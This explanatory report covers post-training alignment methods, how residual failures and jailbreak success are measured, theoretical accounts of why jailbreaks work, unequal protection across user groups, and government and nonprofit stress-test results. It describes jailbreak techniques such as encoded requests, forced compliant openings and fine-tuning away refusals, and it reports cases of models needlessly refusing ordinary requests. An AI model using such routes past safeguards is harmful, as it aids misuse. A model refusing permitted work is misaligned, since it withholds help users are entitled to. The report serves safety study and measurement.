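# How well post-training alignment holds up in deployed AI models, and whether it serves all users equally

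## What post-training does and how its failures are counted

Large language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people use for many purposes, including homework, medical questions and programming. Developers train the models in two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, mainly through example answers and people's preferences between answers. The aim is an assistant that tells the truth, helps with ordinary requests and declines seriously harmful ones.

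Post-training only partly succeeds in making a model behave as people intend, which is the aim of AI alignment. A model may explain to one person how to make a dangerous drug and refuse to tell another how to store bleach safely. Residual misalignment is behaviour that still goes against what the developer or user intended after post-training. The term includes needless refusals and invented facts, and it doesn't imply that the model has secret goals.

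How much misalignment remains after post-training, and which users encounter it, are empirical questions. The failure rates people cite measure different things, so rates of 63% and 0.035% can both be correct for the same model.

### From predicting text to answering people

A model that has only been pre-trained may respond to a question about what to take for a headache with three more questions about headaches, because many web pages look like that. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this as a mismatch between two objectives, predicting the next token on a webpage and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They adopted the goal, from earlier work, that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless.

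Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to do the labelling, and their SFT set contained about 13,000 prompts.

Good answers are slow to write, and it is often easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that. The model produces several answers to a prompt and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings. A common assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, turns scores into probabilities:

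P(people prefer A to B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from the model that SFT produced, because the reward model is only accurate on answers like those it learned from.

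Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal with less machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the mathematics of RLHF. For any reward and any drift penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward / β). Turn that around and the reward equals β × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt compete, the extra term cancels. So there is no need to train a separate reward model. Developers can take pairs of answers and minimise

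−log σ(β × log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β × log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each step makes the preferred answer likelier and the rejected one less likely, and the steps are largest where the model has the order most wrong. DPO also generates no fresh answers during training, as the engineering overview *Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and that removes a good deal of the work in RLHF.

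Developers now often use these methods in sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are all public. The institute post-trains them with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. For the larger model, pre-training and its extensions took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

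Post-training teaches models to refuse in the same way it teaches other behavior. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The model samples three answers to each harmful prompt. If these include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, the two become a training pair in which the refusal is preferred. Training must also teach the model to prefer answering harmless prompts, because otherwise it could score well by refusing everything.

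The result therefore depends on who supplied the preferences. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, that the data was almost entirely in English, and that the contractors disagreed with each other on many examples. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once.

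### The model and the system around it

Almost everyone who uses a chatbot interacts with a deployed system, which combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation), filters and monitoring. For its Astra model, OpenAI lists refusals from post-training, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse. A classifier here is a separate program that scans requests, answers or the model's internal activity and can block a reply. In this report, "safeguards" means all of these protections, including trained refusals.

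A company can tighten or loosen a filter without retraining the model, because the filter runs outside the model and trained refusals are part of its parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, gets the trained refusals but not the developer's filters, and can remove the refusals with further training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical parameters. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Whether "the model" will help with a particular piece of security research therefore depends on which product the person has.

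Filters also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced changes to a filter that had been catching everyday health questions, such as requests to interpret lab results. When the filter fired, the system switched to a less capable model. The user may therefore get a weaker answer instead of a refusal, and testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

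Testing one layer alone can also overstate what an attacker gets from the finished product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes jailbreak tests on the model without its full production safeguards. These tests are a sensible way to check one layer, but a classifier in the finished product may still block an attack that gets past the trained refusals.

### Attack success and ordinary failure

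A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It might be a role-play scenario, a request in code, or a long conversation that gradually approaches a forbidden subject. Researchers look for jailbreaks in stress tests, also called red-teaming, in which they deliberately try to make the model fail. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer.

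Even if each attempt is unlikely to work, an attacker can keep trying until one does. If each attempt independently has a chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten attempts, about 63% for a hundred, and more than 99% for five hundred.

The result here depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose two hypothetical models each fail on 1% of single attempts. In the first, every harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt. In the second, one request in a hundred always gets through and the other ninety-nine never do. After a hundred attempts per request, an attacker has answers to about 63% of requests from the first model but only 1% from the second.

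Published figures mix these ways of counting. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that an "attack success rate" often counts goals, such as getting instructions for a phishing site, rather than attempts. A goal may count as met if any of several hundred responses succeeds, or the test may allow only one response. They liken comparing such rates to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. An attack success rate is close to uninterpretable without the number of attempts allowed.

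The list of goals needs checking as well. Chouldechova and colleagues found a "harmful" test prompt that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. If a model answers it, the test records a successful attack, even though there is nothing wrong with answering it.

Prevalence is the share of ordinary conversations in which a given failure occurs, whether or not anyone tried to cause it. Suppose a model gives unsafe medical advice in 35 of every 100,000 conversations, or 0.035%. Almost no user will ever see this failure, but it will occur 35,000 times over 100 million conversations.

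OpenAI forecasts its failure rates per 100,000 conversation turns (single exchanges), not per 100,000 conversations. If an average conversation has ten turns and multiple failures rarely occur in the same conversation, 3.5 failures per 100,000 turns is about the same as 35 per 100,000 conversations.

Rare failures are also easy to miss before release. If the true failure rate is 35 in 100,000, a developer who tests 1,000 typical conversations has about a 70% chance of seeing no failures. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events almost impossible to observe in testing will still occur at the scale on which people use these models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges that the absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

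Attack success rates and prevalence are not interchangeable, because the first does not measure how many people attack and the second is little guide to what a determined attacker could get. OpenAI builds one of its test sets from conversations on which earlier models did badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Which measure matters more depends on the harm. Attack success matters more for instructions to build a weapon, since the attacker will keep trying and may need only one success. For bad advice to people in distress, the total number of failures across ordinary conversations is closer to what matters.

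### Two kinds of error, and who grades them

Over-refusal means refusing or hedging on a harmless request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) includes an example in which Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, declines to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes several test sets that researchers use to check for over-refusal, made up of safe prompts that seem risky. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be a prompt of this kind.

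Imagine a model with an adjustable level of caution, and give it 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

| Setting | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 100 | 10 | 910 |
| Cautious | 20 | 150 | 1,130 |

More caution cuts the harmful answers by 80 and adds 140 needless refusals. Both changes raise the total refusal rate, so the rate alone does not distinguish them. A model that refuses exactly half of these 2,000 requests might be refusing every harmful request and no harmless one, or it might be refusing at random.

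Real traffic makes the trade look different again, because most people ask harmless things. Suppose 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful and the rates from the table still hold. Then the cautious setting prevents eight harmful answers and refuses about 14,000 more harmless requests. That might be a bargain if the eight concern biological weapons. It would be absurd if they concern rude jokes. (Test prompts that look risky also draw more refusals than everyday ones, so the true cost would probably be lower.)

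This trade-off applies when adjusting a single setting in one model. Better training can reduce both errors, and one model can be worse than another on both. That is a good reason to report them separately, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* does.

"Refused" and "harmless" are different labels. Anthropic reports a *harmless response rate*, the share of harmful prompts for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Its card describes a model that declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details about how to inject more safely. That answer refuses the explicit request but may still be graded as harmful. A response can also be harmless without being a refusal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labels refusal and harm separately, which allows for a response that neither refuses nor complies.

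Sorting thousands of such answers by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic faults in these judges, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and to the position of an answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) shows that similar judges tend to make the same mistakes, so taking a majority vote among several judges helps less than one might hope.

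The arithmetic of judge error is simple and rather alarming for rare failures:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would report a harmful rate of 27.7% in a stress test where the true rate is 30%, which is tolerable. In ordinary traffic with a true rate of 35 per 100,000, the same judge would report about 1,031 per 100,000. That is almost thirty times too high, and about 97% of the flagged answers would be harmless. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates miss real failures, while overestimates create false alarms and send auditors to the wrong places.

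If the two error rates are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a sample of answers that people have graded. Comparing groups of users requires a separate sample for each group. Suppose 5% of answers are harmful in both English and a low-resource language (one with little text available for training). The judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in each language, but catches 90% of the harmful ones in English and only 60% in the other language. It will report about 5.5% for English and 4.0% for the other language, so the model will appear safer in the language where the judge misses more harmful answers.

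### What "equally" could mean

A model might serve people equally in at least three senses. It could protect them equally from harmful answers, so that a dangerous reply is no more likely in Swahili than in English. It could be equally useful to them on harmless requests, where refusals and vaguer or poorer answers all reduce usefulness. Safety Cost is one attempt to measure how much of this usefulness safety training removes in each language. Or people could be equally exposed to harm when the model fails, which depends on what happens after they receive the answer.

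A city might offer a health chatbot in two languages, one of which most residents speak. Speakers of the minority language would have fewer pharmacists they can talk to, and the leaflet in the medicine box wouldn't be translated for them.

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers per 1,000 risky requests | 20 | 20 |
| Refusals per 1,000 harmless requests | 10 | 120 |
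| People who act on one of the 20 dangerous answers | 2 | 10 |

The chatbot gives both groups the same number of dangerous answers, so a safety test that counted only those answers would show no difference between them. But speakers of the second language get twelve times as many needless refusals, and they come to harm from dangerous answers five times as often. Retraining the model could narrow the gap in refusals. The gap in harm has more to do with pharmacists and leaflets, though fewer dangerous answers would help both groups.

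People who never use the chatbot are also exposed to harm from it. If a model writes a convincing fake invoice, the user gets what they asked for, and whoever pays the invoice loses money. The invoice counts as one harmful answer in a prevalence measure, whether it fools nobody or a thousand people.

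## Theoretical reasons why failures remain and fall unevenly

Several researchers have argued that post-training leaves failures for reasons that more of the same training won't remove. Some of these arguments are theorems about idealised models, and others are hypotheses supported by a few experiments. Most are about attackers, and only some give a reason to expect that one group of users will encounter more failures than another.

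### Helpfulness against safety

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why jailbreaks work. One is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a user can write a prompt for which refusing would mean ignoring an instruction or producing text that would look very odd there. The model may then fail to refuse.

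Training rewards several things, and some prompts set them against each other, but that alone doesn't show that safety sometimes loses. Wei and colleagues point to the penalty that RLHF applies when a model drifts from its starting point. Because of this penalty, even safety training trades some safety for staying close to the old model. Under the formula behind DPO, the odds of a harmful answer against a refusal after ideal training equal the starting odds times exp(−reward gap / β). If the starting model complies 10% of the time and refuses 90%, the refusal earns 5 points more, and β is 1, the trained model still complies about 0.07% of the time. No finite reward brings that to zero, though developers can make it very small. The argument therefore shows that some failures remain, but not that there are many.

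Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, measured the conflict directly in reward models. They trained one model on human comparisons of helpfulness, one on human comparisons of harmlessness, and one on both. Then they gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and checked which it scored higher.

| Training comparisons | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
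|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness data identifies the more helpful answer no better than chance. Adding helpfulness data recovers most of that accuracy, but the model then scores the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the pairs. A chatbot trained on those scores would be rewarded for harmful answers in such cases.

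Wei and colleagues call their other explanation *mismatched generalisation*. Pre-training covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model can pick up abilities in settings where it was never trained to refuse. In their tests, GPT-4 could understand requests written in a certain text encoding, and it sometimes answered the harmful ones. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't have this weakness because it mostly couldn't understand the encoded requests.

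They tried 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own red-teaming. For each prompt, at least one attack worked on each model, though not every attempt succeeded. Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play attacks, and even refused a harmless request in the same style, but other methods worked on it. Both models are long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The explanation has held up better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for it from combinations of techniques that a model can resist individually.

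Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't fix these failures, because larger models gain new abilities faster than safety training covers them. They conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their argument depends on how far safety training transfers. If a model learned a general notion of harm and applied it in every format and language, gaps in the training wouldn't matter much. They couldn't see either company's training data, so they could only confirm their explanation indirectly.

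This argument gives a reason to expect unequal protection. If models learn to refuse mostly from English examples, they should give more harmful answers in languages they learned in pre-training but rarely saw in safety training. The danger should be greatest in languages a model knows moderately well, since a model that barely understands a language can't help with much. Equal rates of harmful answers across languages with very unequal safety data would count against the argument.

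### A theorem about behaviour that training leaves behind

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that some prompt will always bring back bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and write the probabilities that a model assigns to text as a mixture:

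P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad one before anybody has typed anything. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- After any prompt whatsoever, the average score of P₋ is no higher than some negative number γ.
- The two components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as a difference in log probability. (This β has nothing to do with the drift penalty.)

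Then for any small ε there is a prompt of about

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score falls below γ + ε.

The proof works much like Bayesian updating. A reader who finds a body on page one of an unknown book starts to think it is a crime novel. Likewise, each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds of P₋ by about e^β. If α is one in a million and β is 5, three such sentences take the odds from a million to one against to about three to one in favour. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences.

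Those values are plausible. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate β at 5 to 20 and ln(1/α) at 18 to 30. They couldn't extract a real P₋, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to show the bad behaviour and prompted the ordinary chat model with its output. A few sentences were enough to push the chat model towards the same behaviour. They also found that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pre-trained one. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger.

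The proof seems valid, but it is less clear that real models fit its assumptions. Any distribution can be split into two parts, and an α above zero is plausible because no finite reward removes an answer completely. The assumption that P₋ stays bad after every possible prompt is much stronger. A model could be capable of rudeness without containing any component that remains rude whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how well real models match the mixture to future work. The scores also apply to single sentences, and the experiments concerned agreeableness and hostility to immigration. Producing one bad sentence is very different from producing a page of accurate instructions for something dangerous.

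Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. A standing instruction to behave well forces the attacker to write more, roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also increase the amount the attacker must write. Returning the best of n generated answers adds (ln n)/β sentences to the attack, or about one sentence for a hundred answers when β is 5.

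None of these defences can withhold an answer the way a filter can. Picking the best of a hundred answers still returns one of them, even if all hundred are bad. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a deployed system whose classifier blocks the prompt or the reply. Extending it would require showing that some prompt both misaligns the model and gets past the filter. Such prompts may well exist for many filters, but that needs its own evidence.

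*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concerns a different limit, the best result any alignment method could achieve with a fixed reward and starting model. A model could reach that limit and still be vulnerable to the prompts that Wolf and colleagues describe.

If the mixture picture is right, failures should become more common as the hostile text in a conversation gets longer, and improvements in average behaviour should protect the bare model surprisingly little. The theorem gives no reason to expect differences between groups of users.

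### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A more specific weakness is that safety training may mostly affect the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with their pre-trained base models. They measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

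The opening words of a response strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize." When Qi and colleagues made the pre-trained Llama model begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model without safety training can look fairly safe if its answers start the right way, since text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to comply. Conversely, once a safety-trained model's answer had started to comply, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

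Ordinary training makes this shortcut easy to learn. Human-written example answers don't start out harmful and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores only for answers it produces itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

Based on this diagnosis, Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and the resulting model resisted several common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) goes further by changing the order of training. Across three models, this method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO, and the improvement held well into the answer.

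*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and read the model's internal state at that point. The state carried a clear signal that the content was harmful, and the signal grew clearer as the answer went on. The failure therefore seems to occur more because training hasn't connected this information to stopping than because the model lacks it.

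Shallow refusals should be easy to damage. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, six small training updates on harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. The researchers also cite earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety. This suggests that protection may be unintentionally unequal, with people who use a company's customised copy of an open-weight model getting weaker refusals than people who use the original. Filters that read the whole answer should help, because they don't depend on how it starts.

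### One score for everyone

People disagree about what counts as "harmful" or "helpful", a complication left out of the arguments so far. The usual way of training a reward model averages over this disagreement.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Let d be A's score minus B's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers A is σ(d), where σ is the logistic function. Fitting the reward model means choosing the d that makes the observed votes most likely, which is the d that maximises

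0.6 × ln σ(d) + 0.4 × ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this expression is 0.6 − σ(d), so its maximum is where σ(d) = 0.6, which means d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The reward model applies that gap to everyone, including the 40% who prefer the other answer. It would learn the same gap if there were no factions and every rater were a bit unsure. Reinforcement learning can then make the model give the answer preferred by a modest majority almost every time. If the two answers start out equally likely, the trained model's odds of giving A are exp(0.41/β), where β is the drift penalty. The model gives A 60% of the time when β is 1, and about 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

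With more than two answers, the majority's favorite doesn't always win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the probability that a rater prefers an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival with 60% of the vote, so it averages 0.6. Answer B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, so it averages 0.7 and ranks first. Critics have long complained that Borda voting can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) applies this complaint to RLHF.

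The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on them, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers, not how much the choice matters to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot and the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the chatbot's users are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the other 20%. The mention makes the answer 3.2 points better on average. But users vote four to one against it, so the reward model scores it ln 4, or about 1.39, below leaving it out, and the students who most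 need the information stop getting it.

A better algorithm can't fully fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always reveal which answer has the highest average benefit. They also show that the problem disappears if hidden differences between raters act like the same random noise on every answer. They warn against simply giving strong preferences more weight, because a chatbot shouldn't always cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

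They propose training the reward model to predict a spread of possible scores for each answer. A wide spread suggests that raters disagreed or judged by different standards. Developers can then be cautious and rank answers by the bottom of the spread. On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, this cut the share of jailbreak pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher from 25.1% to 13.4%, while agreement about helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. They tested only reward models, not a chatbot trained with one. Caution also seems better suited to jailbreaks than to the Pell Grant example, because people disagree about the value of information that most of them don't want, and a cautious ranking would push that information down.

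Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, are more directly concerned with minorities. They define a group's alignment gap as the reward it would get from a model trained for that group alone, minus the reward it gets from the shared model. Their "impossibility result" puts a floor under the gap:

gap ≥ c × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and c depends on technical features of the training. With two groups split 80 to 20, the factor (1 − η) is 0.2 for the majority and 0.8 for the minority.

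The result requires that the reward be a weighted sum of bounded features and that ε be positive, so it gives no guarantee for a group whose preferences aren't distinctive enough. The exact formula also calls for some caution. The proof sketch squares the mismatch between the group's reward and the shared one, which would seem to give (ε(1 − η))² instead of ε(1 − η), though the direction is the same either way. "Impossibility" is a strong word for the result, since a single score obviously can't be ideal for two groups that want different things, but the link to group size is useful.

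Even under the theorem, a single reward model can learn to score answers differently when the prompt reveals the relevant difference between users. A student who mentions a low income could then hear about the grant. But this only helps people who disclose such things, and a model that adapts to who someone seems to be might also give worse answers to people who seem less educated.

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters and varied the ratio between them. With equal numbers, the reward model correctly predicted 70.4% of the first group's choices and 66.8% of the second's. When the second group outnumbered the first ten to one, accuracy fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing, and rose to 71.6% for the majority.

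Their remedy sorts raters into groups according to their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and repeatedly trains the chatbot to do better for whichever group is worst off. In one of their tests, the minority preferred the resulting model to the starting one 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on a single reward with the ten-to-one data. The majority did slightly better as well. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since GPT-4 also judged the answers and there were only 50 test prompts. An obvious drawback of the rule is that a tiny group with unusual tastes could steer the chatbot for everyone.

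If averaging raters' preferences matters in practice, people from groups with few raters should get less useful answers, even to harmless requests. Translating the existing safety data into their language wouldn't fix that, because the translated data would still reflect other people's preferences.

### Accidental lessons

Post-training data comes in separate batches, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, but the batches can also teach unintended ones. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that involved invoices and vouchers. In both cases the model seems to have tied a reasonable behaviour, such as correcting people or refusing to help with fraud, to a superficial feature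 of the prompt.

Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search. A language model writes prompts with various combinations of features, a judge scores the answers for a chosen failure, and the next round reuses the features that scored well. All 75 of the final prompts for needless refusals triggered them in Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% did in Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to find failures, these numbers don't show how common they are. When Murray and colleagues rephrased the prompts and sampled many answers, most of the failure types still occurred in tens of percent of the answers, so they weren't just due to particular wording.

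The best evidence about causes comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. About 250 of its training examples correct false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained versions with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true claims. Both changes reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims. These experiments are much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but they changed only the supervised fine-tuning data and left out full reinforcement learning. Early evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can either weaken or strengthen these behaviors.

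Accidental triggers could easily affect some users more than others. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with computer code, apparently because words like "elucidate" appear mostly in its coding data. Someone who learned English from formal textbooks might run into this more often than a native speaker who writes casually. Murray and colleagues didn't test that, but their account predicts this kind of difference. It should depend on the user's writing style, occur even when the questions mean the same thing, and shrink when developers rebalance the data.

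Post-training can also undo some of what a model learned in pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a small model, each pre-trained on a different mixture of text about AI. In scenarios that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. A version also trained on many synthetic stories about AIs behaving well chose it 9% of the time.

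All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO, which reduced misalignment in the worst models but slightly increased it in the best one. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, that model still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary web text.

Tice and colleagues blame a mismatch between the synthetic stories, which were about dangers such as deception and power-seeking, and the safety examples in post-training, which were mostly about toxic content and misuse. If so, this is another case of safety training that covers too little. But post-training might instead move every model towards a similar, intermediate level of alignment, whatever the examples are about. It is also hard to explain simply why the version trained on extra stories about AIs behaving *badly* ended up less misaligned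 after post-training than the version trained on ordinary text.

The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and Tice and colleagues trained each version once. The two-choice format is also a weakness. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes a model that answered a question safely in its own words, then failed to pick the safe option when the same question was multiple-choice. If the mismatch explanation is right, adding cases of deception and power-seeking to the post-training data should remove the increase. Tice and colleagues leave that test to future work.

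## Stress tests by people and automated auditors

If post-training always leaves some failures behind, determined testers should be able to find them, and so far they nearly always have. The amount of work this takes varies greatly between systems. Testers have measured it in expert hours, dollars and attempts.

### Hours of expert work

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests of a given kind. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. Not all of that research concerned safeguards, but AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. Once jailbroken, the systems answered forbidden questions about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

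The best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made the older system answer requests about biological misuse. Getting such answers from the newer system required a new method and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

This comparison rests on one search per system, and luck greatly affects how long a search takes. If every minute of searching is equally likely to bring success, two equally well-defended systems would produce a gap this large in this direction only about 2% of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But a true ratio of 5 or 300 between the systems' average search times would also fit the result reasonably well. AISI doesn't name the systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from six months of progress and how much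 from who built them.

How well a system resists jailbreaks clearly depends on who built it. AISI found that some recent systems fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone can look up, while others of about the same age took specialists many hours. Resistance also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that AISI's testers needed five hours to get past safeguards on biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some filters cover only one subject, and a subject with few innocent uses is easier to block without getting in the way of other users. Even within a well-defended subject, AISI found malicious requests that a system simply answered.

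More capable models don't seem to be much safer. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language that its filter can't. AISI attributes most of the difference in resistance to how much effort developers put into their defences, which fits Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone won't fix jailbreaks.

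If finding a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work, that would stop a casual attacker but not a well-funded group, and the first person to find one can share it until the developer patches it. Expert hours may also become a worse measure of security as attacks are automated. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

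Open-weight models are a separate problem because the developer can't patch a copy on somebody else's computer. Davies estimates that they are 15 times easier to break than closed systems. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the data before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models and mostly preserved their other abilities, but that further training might undo it.

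In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off the cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do. The results are among AISI's most striking of 2026, but they have no bearing on safeguards.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and used software to recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would spend to find a universal attack.

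| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,000 (none found) |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,000 (none found) |

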